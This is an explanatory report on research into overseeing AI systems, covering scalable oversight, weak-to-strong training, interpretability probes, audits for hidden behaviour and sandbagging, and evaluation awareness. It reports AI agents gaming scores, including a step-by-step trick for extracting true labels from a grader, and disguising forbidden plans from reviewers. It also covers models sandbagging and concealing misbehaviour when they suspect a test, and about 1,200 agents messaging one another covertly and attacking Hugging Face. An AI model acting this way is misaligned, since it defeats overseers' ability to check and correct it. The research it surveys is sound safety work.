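When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

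The experiments show what AI systems can do when told to persuade, but not whether a system would try to persuade anyone for a purpose of its own. Such a system could choose when to persuade and on what topic, and might talk to the same overseer every day for a year, renewing an effect that would otherwise fade. On the other hand, the participants were paid volunteers with no particular reason to be suspicious. A trained overseer who expected persuasion and could look up the claims might resist it better.

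Overseers could also limit the length and speed of a system's messages, as the researchers did. However, they would learn less from the system, and even with these limits the researchers' AI was as persuasive as coached debating champions.

### How oversight fails as the gap grows

A person with no help is a weak overseer, and scalable oversight is supposed to do better. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well it works at different capability gaps. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rate both players on the Elo scale that chess uses. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%, because

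$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{400/400}} = \frac{1}{11}$$

In Engels and colleagues' model, each player has one rating for general capability and another for skill at the particular game. Skill at the game rises with general capability only over a middle range. Below that range a player is too weak to do the task at all, and above it extra capability makes no difference.

They fitted the model to four games and calculated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points ahead in general capability:

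- 51.7% in Debate
- 13.5% in Mafia, a party game in which some players have secret roles and lie about them
- 10.0% in Backdoor Code, which concerns hidden flaws in software
- 9.4% in Wargames.

The rates fall further as the system gets stronger. In Mafia, the rules determine who the liars are, so the truth is not in doubt. Outside a game, an overseer would also have to work out what the truth is.

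Debate does far better than the other three games, which gives some support to the theory behind it, but oversight by debate would still fail nearly half the time. The proofs give a better result because they assume optimal play. The percentages depend on Engels and colleagues' model, and the AI systems of 2025 were weaker than today's, so the ranking of the games and the downward trend are probably more informative than the exact figures.

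Engels and colleagues also study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. A simplified calculation shows why this might help. Suppose the final system is 600 points ahead of the first overseer, but that overseeing is easier than evading oversight, by an amount worth 300 points. Under the chess formula, direct oversight then succeeds 15% of the time. Three steps of 200 points each succeed 64% of the time, and the chance that all three succeed is

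$$0.64^3 \approx 0.26$$

With six steps of 100 points, each step is more likely to succeed, at 76%, but the chance that all six succeed is only 19%. So there is a best number of steps, which Engels and colleagues work out how to find in their model. Nesting depends heavily on the overseer's built-in advantage of 300 points. Without it, direct oversight of the final system would succeed 3% of the time, and using three steps would lower this to about 1%.

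### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

In *weak-to-strong* training, a small model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and researchers train a larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for people and the larger one for a superhuman system. The larger model can become more accurate than the small model if it already has the relevant abilities and training only needs to bring them out. If this worked well enough, people could train a system to do things they could neither do nor explain.

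Researchers measure success as the share of the gap that the student closes:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{a - w}{s - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $a$ is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and $s$ is the accuracy the student would have reached with correct labels. If $w$ is 60% and $s$ is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

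In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student model with four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better, and the true answers came from existing labelled datasets. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which recovered 97% after five days and about $18,000.

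This figure overstates how well weak supervision works. The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on those labels. These scores helped them choose among methods, but nobody overseeing a superhuman system would have the right answers needed to compute them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become part of the development process.

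In a fairer test of the methods, the researchers applied two of them to mathematics and coding problems, adjusting only their settings. One worked on both, and the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When they tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect that they applied the method badly.

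The agents also cheated, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one, so they could score well without using the teacher at all. On coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also found a way to extract true labels from the scoring system:

1. Find the test examples whose predicted labels are least certain.
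2. Submit the full set of predictions with one label for such an example.
3. Submit it again with the other label and everything else unchanged.
4. Keep whichever label scored higher.

After the researchers patched the holes they found, the agents found others. People could recognise each trick once they saw it, but they could not have known from the score alone that anything was wrong.

People also understood the agents' genuine discoveries. Wen and colleagues call some of them "alien", but say that checking the methods took far less time than inventing them would have. They doubt that this will last if training rewards only results. They suggest training the agents for *legibility*, so that a weaker checker can follow their solutions. This would make explanation part of what the agents learn, but it would also need some safeguard against rationalisations that are easy to follow.

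### Automated researchers as overseers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned similar agents to correct ten failures in other models' behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

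These experiments defined success by published benchmarks. The best methods improved scores on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the target behaviour was stating something the model "privately knows to be false when pressured", so misleading people with true statements did not count as deception.

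Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to suggest ideas. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. The agents also had very little to beat on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

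In the experiment most relevant to weak overseers, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's training for good behaviour. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% in an automated behavioural audit, an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. The released model, with the company's full training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were very close in capability, with 156 and 158 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, so the experiment provides little evidence about an overseer much less capable than the system it oversees.

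Before each run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it, and it could not change the paper after seeing the results. A second model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. This is a practical way to make explanations more faithful when the training program is of manageable length, but nobody could check an explanation against the billions of parameters that the program produces.

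After the runs, a monitor searched all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent reran an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. This fits the definition of deception used here, although the plan was easy to understand when read. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating.

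The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that the agents ran on, and a model may well miss tricks that it would classify as legitimate. If it caught only half of the cheating, the true share was nearly 5%. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. They also point out that this approach can't correct a failure for which nobody has built a benchmark, and new or rare failures in more capable models are likely to lack one.

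### Whether people can trust the overseer

If one AI system oversees another, people need a reason to trust the overseer. Durán and Jongsma raise the same objection to programs that explain black boxes. Part of the answer is again to test the overseer on cases where people know the truth. People can also choose an overseer that is less capable than the system it oversees and therefore easier to test. It is still doubtful whether an overseer's record on known cases is good evidence of how well it makes the judgements that matter most.

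Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that it may not, even if the overseer is honest. They imagine a chain in which each generation of AI systems does the research needed to decide whether the next is safe. Some of that work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. Other parts, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, have no clear standard of success, and people judge them badly.

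Training on human approval makes this worse, because it removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. That filename is easy to spot, but a model might pick up much subtler clues that no reviewer would think to check.

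They worry especially about combining evidence. Suppose people initially think it equally likely that a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals or that it isn't. An AI overseer then produces ten reassuring studies, each twice as likely to come out that way if the system is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety become

$$2^{10} : 1 = 1{,}024 : 1$$

But suppose all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, and people still see a 10% chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, the studies reveal nothing and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is then

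$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1{,}025} \approx 0.051$$

or about 1 in 20, roughly fifty times the first estimate. Every study could be sound given the assumption, and the conclusion would still be far too confident. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions in this way. Using overseers from several developers might help, though they may have learned from much of the same data.

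According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate and similar methods do not yet solve this problem. These methods break a large question into smaller ones, but somebody still has to judge how the uncertain answers fit together. In most sciences, later work would expose a mistake in that judgment, but with AI, people might discover it only after releasing a dangerous system.

Researchers who favour delegation don't claim to have solved this. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, has conceded that the field is still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. He is aiming for a more modest system, about as good at alignment research as people are, that researchers would trust more than themselves. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sees an obstacle in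 training, which can teach a model not to mention the flaws in its own work because admitting them lowers its reward.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer and the overseer can't, or on finished research projects that a model has not seen. Both tests would show whether an automated overseer's judgements are sound when someone can still check them. Neither test covers arguments that no expert can follow, though Bowkis and colleagues expect that such arguments may become necessary for superintelligent systems.

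Delegation can also leave people less able to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators lose the skills they need to take over from a machine because they so rarely use them. They cite research in which programmers who supervised coding agents became less familiar with the code and struggled to fix even simple problems. Developers often train later models on people's reactions to earlier ones, so if tired overseers approve bad work, the next model may learn to produce more of it.

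## Experiments that look for deception inside models and in their stated reasoning

Overseers who cannot judge a system's work can still examine the system for signs of deception. *Behavioural tests* use only its inputs and outputs, while *white-box methods* read or change its internal states. Amodei's call for a kind of brain scan assumes that white-box methods can catch deception that behavioural tests miss. Researchers can test this assumption by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is.

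### Reading and changing internal states

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called *activations*, often thousands of them in a large model. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

A *probe* is a small program that looks for one particular thing in the activations. To build one for deception, researchers collect honest and dishonest answers, record the model's activations on each, and find weights that separate the two groups. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

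$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is the probability that the answer is dishonest. With just two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and $b = -1$, the total is 1.5 and $p$ is about 82%. A probe can also learn the wrong thing. If the dishonest examples happened to be longer, the probe might only be detecting length.

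Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million answers, it would flag 90 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones.

Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should look for. With a *sparse autoencoder*, they try to list a model's concepts without naming them first. The method grew out of a problem with studying *neurons*, the individual units in a network's layers. Many neurons seem to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions. On this account, each concept is a pattern across many activations, and the patterns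 overlap. A network might represent 50,000 concepts with 4,000 activations, as long as only a few concepts come up at once.

The autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It rewrites the activations $h$ as a much longer list of features $f$, and then tries to rebuild the originals from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2 f + b_2$$

In a common version, training adjusts $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

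$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part penalises mistakes in rebuilding the activations, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. People or other AI models then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used sparse autoencoders to extract many interpretable features from a very small one-layer language model. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a rap about the field, mentions that sparse autoencoders later did worse than even simple methods on the AxBench benchmark. Researchers have also tried them on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and concluded that the usual summary scores often cannot show whether an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

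A probe or an autoencoder can show that a pattern accompanies some behaviour, but not that the pattern causes it. To test for causes, researchers *intervene* by changing the activations while the model is running. In *steering*, they might subtract the average activations on dishonest answers from the average on honest ones, then add the difference to the model's activations to push it towards honesty. In *ablation*, they remove a pattern and see what changes. An intervention can put a model into a state it would never reach in normal use, so researchers need to interpret its effects carefully.

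### Searching for planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. Such experiments are hard to repeat because the teams know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and had an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examine them.

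The researchers chose 14 behaviours to plant in Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose parameters are public. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another wrote code that worked only on the test cases and presented it as a complete solution. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used two kinds of further training to make the models less likely to confess, which gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

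The investigator could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Investigator's tools | Kind of method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of raw text for the model to continue | Behavioural | 58.0% |
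| Chat and batches of messages that the model writes as if it were the user | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of answers whose opening words the investigator's side supplies | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from an automated auditing program | Behavioural | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts at once. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chatting.

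The five white-box tools helped most on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Behavioural tools also struggled on the hardest group, which combined the stronger training with example conversations. In that group, no tool of either kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

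White-box tools sometimes revealed things that chatting missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With the easiest version of this model, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. With two of the behavioural tools, it succeeded in 15 runs.

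Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped expose it. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

Steering towards honesty was the worst tool overall because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. Overseers would have to check such a confession before using it as evidence of deception.

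An investigator can also have the right evidence and fail to understand it. In the model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made the connection, so these results don't show how useful the same tools would be to a skilled human or a better AI model.

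The benchmark's scoring was also generous. The investigator had ten guesses, and every model had a hidden behaviour, so the investigator never had to decide whether one was present.

### When some of the models are harmless

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game that did require this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that conceal their ability during tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Such a model could appear too weak to be dangerous. One team prepared five models, two of which scored worse on certain tests than they could have. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits meant to confuse the investigators.

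The investigating team, three or four people with 160 hours of work between them, had to say which models were sandbagging. They read the models' answers, tried different prompts and used probes for deception. They classified one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. This is only one game, and someone tossing a coin for each model would do this badly about one time in five:

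$$\frac{1 + 5}{2^5} = \frac{6}{32} \approx 0.19$$

The deception probes had correctly pointed to Cedar on many of the tests, so in this case looking inside the model worked better than reading its answers. But the probes also reacted to one of the harmless habits, an overuse of double negatives. The team found the probes' results hard to interpret and validate, and did not trust them enough to rely on them, although many of them were correct.

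In a second round, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. They got two out of five right, identifying Cedar and clearing one of the harmless models. But they became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, which they had caught in the first round. Taylor and colleagues think the team would have done better with more time, although some false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

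Training was better at recovering the concealed ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct worked example from the relevant test brought both sandbagging models up to their full performance, but it sometimes also improved the harmless models, which caused false alarms. This is encouraging for sceptics of explainability, because overseers could measure a model's ability this way without explaining why it underperformed. However, someone has to supply the correct example, and the experimenters got theirs from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. If the capability gap is large enough, overseers may have no correct answer to train on.

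All of these audits share a weakness as evidence about far more capable systems, because people planted the behaviour in models they could still test. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small and interpretable part of a network, which may make their models easier to audit than a model that developed its faults gradually. Taylor and colleagues' models may have been harder to catch in one respect, because researchers trained them directly to underperform, so they did not need to plan it in writing. Neither set of models had a strategy or an objective of its own that deception would serve. A system with such a strategy or objective might hide its deception differently for each audience, or change its approach when it recognised an audit.

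### Nanda's objections to both kinds of test

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. But in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), written partly in response to Amodei's essay, he argued that current research was unlikely to produce highly reliable methods of checking superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability.

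Nanda gives several reasons for doubting white-box methods. The tools make errors. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reconstructs a model's activations only approximately, and the part it misses might matter. Researchers also have no *ground truth*, since nobody has a list of the concepts a model actually uses. Planting a behaviour in a model provides only part of that ground truth, because researchers know what they trained the model to do but not how it does it.

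It is also very hard to prove that a model contains no deception, because a search that finds nothing may have missed it. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. They use a search that would find one 58% of the time, the best overall rate in AuditBench, and that never accuses an innocent model. If the search finds nothing, the remaining risk is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 0.045$$

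or about 4.5%. On AuditBench's hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean search would only lower the risk from 10% to about 8%. Real searches also raise false alarms, so even these figures are optimistic.

Behavioural tests have the same problem, and a capable enough system could recognise them and behave well. Nanda objects that people making the usual case for interpretability hold behavioural tests to a standard that white-box methods do not meet either. He thinks people can make behavioural tests much stronger, for example by questioning many copies of a model that cannot coordinate and looking for inconsistencies, or by setting up situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions.

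He recommends combining several imperfect methods. Two methods that each miss 20% of deceptive models would together miss only 4% if their failures were independent, but the second would add nothing if both missed the same models. It makes sense to combine white-box and behavioural methods because they use different evidence, though a model trained to pass one kind of test may also do well on the other.

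An earlier critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went further and argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. AuditBench mostly supports this view, but the probes that pointed to Cedar count against it, as does Nanda's recent preference for probes. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become a "big convert to probes" because they are simple and boring and they work. According to the host, Robert Wiblin, Nanda also said in the interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

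At the end of 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made this its official direction. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explained that the team would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole models and instead do work it could test on current ones. Researchers would choose a measurable task connected to a safety goal and see whether a method helped with it. One inspiration was Anthropic research in which simple steering dealt with a model's awareness of being tested more effectively than complex methods did.

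Under the pragmatic approach, researchers use an interpretability tool because it performs well on a task they can score, which is close to applying the reliability argument to interpretability itself. That seems reasonable for choosing between tools today, but it gives less guidance on checking a system whose deception nobody can detect by other means.

### Cammarata's claim that networks are readable

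*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, is much more optimistic. In it, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. He had helped to establish the view he now rejects. One of the best-known examples of polysemanticity was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes.

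He thinks most neurons have one main job and pick up related ones as the network learns. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only that it responded to "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two *neuron poles*. He estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

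Chance can explain little of that difference, because a random sample of 500 would usually be within about four percentage points of the true figure. The standard for calling a neuron understood matters more. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the earlier figure of 1.7% and the later one of 90% are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and the tools and the standard have changed too.

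IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", and thought its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. The concern about the definition is fair, because an inventive person could probably find a phrase to cover almost any set of examples. Cammarata, for instance, describes one neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. Such a description is informative only if it predicts what the neuron will do on examples that weren't used to write it.

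*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper Goodfire published on 10 November, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and concisely describable. The researchers had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then evaluated the descriptions in several ways, including using them to simulate how the neurons would fire. They also compared neurons with random directions in the network, a sensible check on whether the descriptions reflect anything special about neurons.

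Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers on an Anthropic fellowship, published partial support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron contributes the name "John" to two unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software, which includes a program called John the Ripper, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

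*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether examining individual neurons helps with safety. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. The researchers could compare each of those models with its version from before that training. Overseers will not always have such a comparison when a model has had a fault from the start.

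If Cammarata's figures are right, a network with a million neurons would still have 60,000 unexplained poles, or 3% of the total. Combinations of neurons are a bigger difficulty. In Nanda's example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Explaining each neuron is a good start, but it does not show what the neurons do together.

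Cammarata, however, expects understanding to build on itself, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing. Mapping a whole network might therefore be easier than looking for deception alone. He suspects that deception consists of smaller parts that people need to study individually. That would make a single deception detector less promising, even if it made the network more readable. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the strongest version of it remains a hypothesis.

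### Words that a model does not write

Another white-box method looks for words that a model is ready to use but may never write. Researchers at Anthropic announced it in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*, and the technical paper is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates which words a given internal state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

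$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how much a small change to the activations $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text would change those in the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of this over many positions in a thousand texts. Averaging picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to talk about, rather than those that happen to affect one sentence. To use the lens, the researchers multiply an internal state by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into words the way the model converts its final layer.

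When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the numbers while the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". When researchers suppressed the patterns that the lens picks out, models could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is better evidence than the word lists alone because it suggests that these patterns contribute to the models' reasoning.

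The researchers also applied the lens to two models trained to misbehave. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited biases in the system that scored it during training. If a deceptive system's internal states usually contained words like these, people might need only a short explanation to know that something was wrong. A blind audit that included harmless models would be a harder test, since the lens could also show "secretly" in a harmless model writing a spy story.

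The researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it produces mostly noise in about the first third of a model's layers. Most of the model's features also lie outside the patterns it detects. The lens depends on the model's vocabulary, which is a particular problem if a very capable system uses concepts that people have no words for. It might describe such a concept with the nearest familiar word and mislead the overseer.

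### The model's written account of itself

The *chain of thought* is the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers or acts. It is far easier to read than activations, and overseers would like to treat it as an explanation. It helps them detect deception only if it is faithful.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note saying that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C more often than it would by chance, the hint is having an effect, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose the model switches on 200 questions and mentions the hint on 120 of them, a disclosure rate of 60%. If 40 of the switches were due to chance, the hint caused only 160, and the true rate could be as high as 75%.

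Even a good score would cover only the hints researchers thought to plant. The model has little reason to hide a professor's opinion, but it might be less open about an influence it would be penalized for. An experiment can also show that the written reasoning omits an influence without showing that the model omitted it to mislead anyone.

Researchers can use the Jacobian lens to look for omissions that nobody planted. In safety tests, Anthropic's researchers found words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" inside models even when the models wrote nothing explicit about them. What a model writes can therefore leave out strategic considerations that overseers would want to know about. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that AI agents may now be able to hide their visible reasoning, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează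 temerile*.

Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, compares the chain of thought to the scrap paper a student uses to work through a maths problem. A student who can't solve the problem in their head has to write down the intermediate steps, which suggests why the chain of thought can still be informative. Nanda similarly argues that models working at the limit of their ability probably need the written text to do the task at all. But a more capable model can do more without writing anything down, so overseers may lose this evidence on tasks that are easy for the model but hard for them. Training that penalises a model for what it writes can also make its reasoning less informative without removing the underlying behaviour.

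Some evidence suggests that what models can report is closely connected to what they reason with. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when they interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the related internal patterns largely undid the improvement. This is encouraging for explanation because the model used some of the same representations to act as it used to explain itself. However, a model might not report those representations when it has a reason not to.

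Goodfire has tried training models directly on their internal signals instead of relying on their written reasoning. Booth describes an experiment in which AI models were given maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded success so strongly that they learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire used a probe to penalise cheating during training and says that this sharply reduced it. So far, it has tested the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. The technique goes against Amodei's advice about training on interpretability tools. Overseers would need a separate check, not used in training, to tell whether a model had stopped cheating or had only learned to satisfy the probe.

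### Removing the recognition of a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models know they are language models and may also know that someone is probably monitoring their chain of thought. This knowledge can affect a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't mention it.

The Jacobian lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" while a model was taking a safety test. When Anthropic's researchers removed the corresponding patterns, some models showed malicious tendencies that they had previously concealed. Once the researchers had found and removed the model's recognition of the test, an ordinary behavioural test could reveal the malicious behaviour, so they did not need to explain it or know where to look for it. This use of interpretability is more modest than scanning a model for deception, and at present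 it seems more practical.

This method still depends on finding every pattern the model uses to recognise a test. If one of them does not match a familiar word, the model may go on behaving well after the researchers have removed the patterns for "fake" and "fictional". Removing patterns could also cause some of the bad behaviour, much as steering towards honesty produced false confessions in AuditBench. Researchers could check this by removing unrelated patterns of the same strength and seeing whether the model misbehaves just as often. If it does, the original intervention may only have disrupted the model.

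## Observations of frontier systems in use

Anthropic ran a check of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported it in the model's *system card*, a developer's account of how it tested a model. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the result. Researchers put the model through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it said it suspected a test. The researchers then steered the model away from patterns in its activations that they thought represented this suspicion. It mentioned tests less often, and with some of the patterns it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, though the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering along random patterns had neither effect, so general disruption probably does not explain the change.

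By the 95% standard used earlier, no failures in 100 independent trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The steered model's worst rate was nearly three times as high. The behavioural test had measured how the model behaves when it usually suspects a test, but overseers want to know how it behaves without that suspicion.

Anthropic did not conclude that the model was scheming. The researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Its predecessor had misbehaved about 11% of the time, so the white-box evidence changed the estimate without showing that the new model was worse than the old one. Only someone with a copy of the model's parameters can run such a check, so most outside overseers of a commercial system cannot.

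Developers still depend heavily on watching what a model does. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) compares this to testing a person by giving them a task and watching what happens. It quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing in September 2026 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up will take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same week and billed it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

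### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without direct internet access.

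Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what AI agents had done there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several groups of machines.

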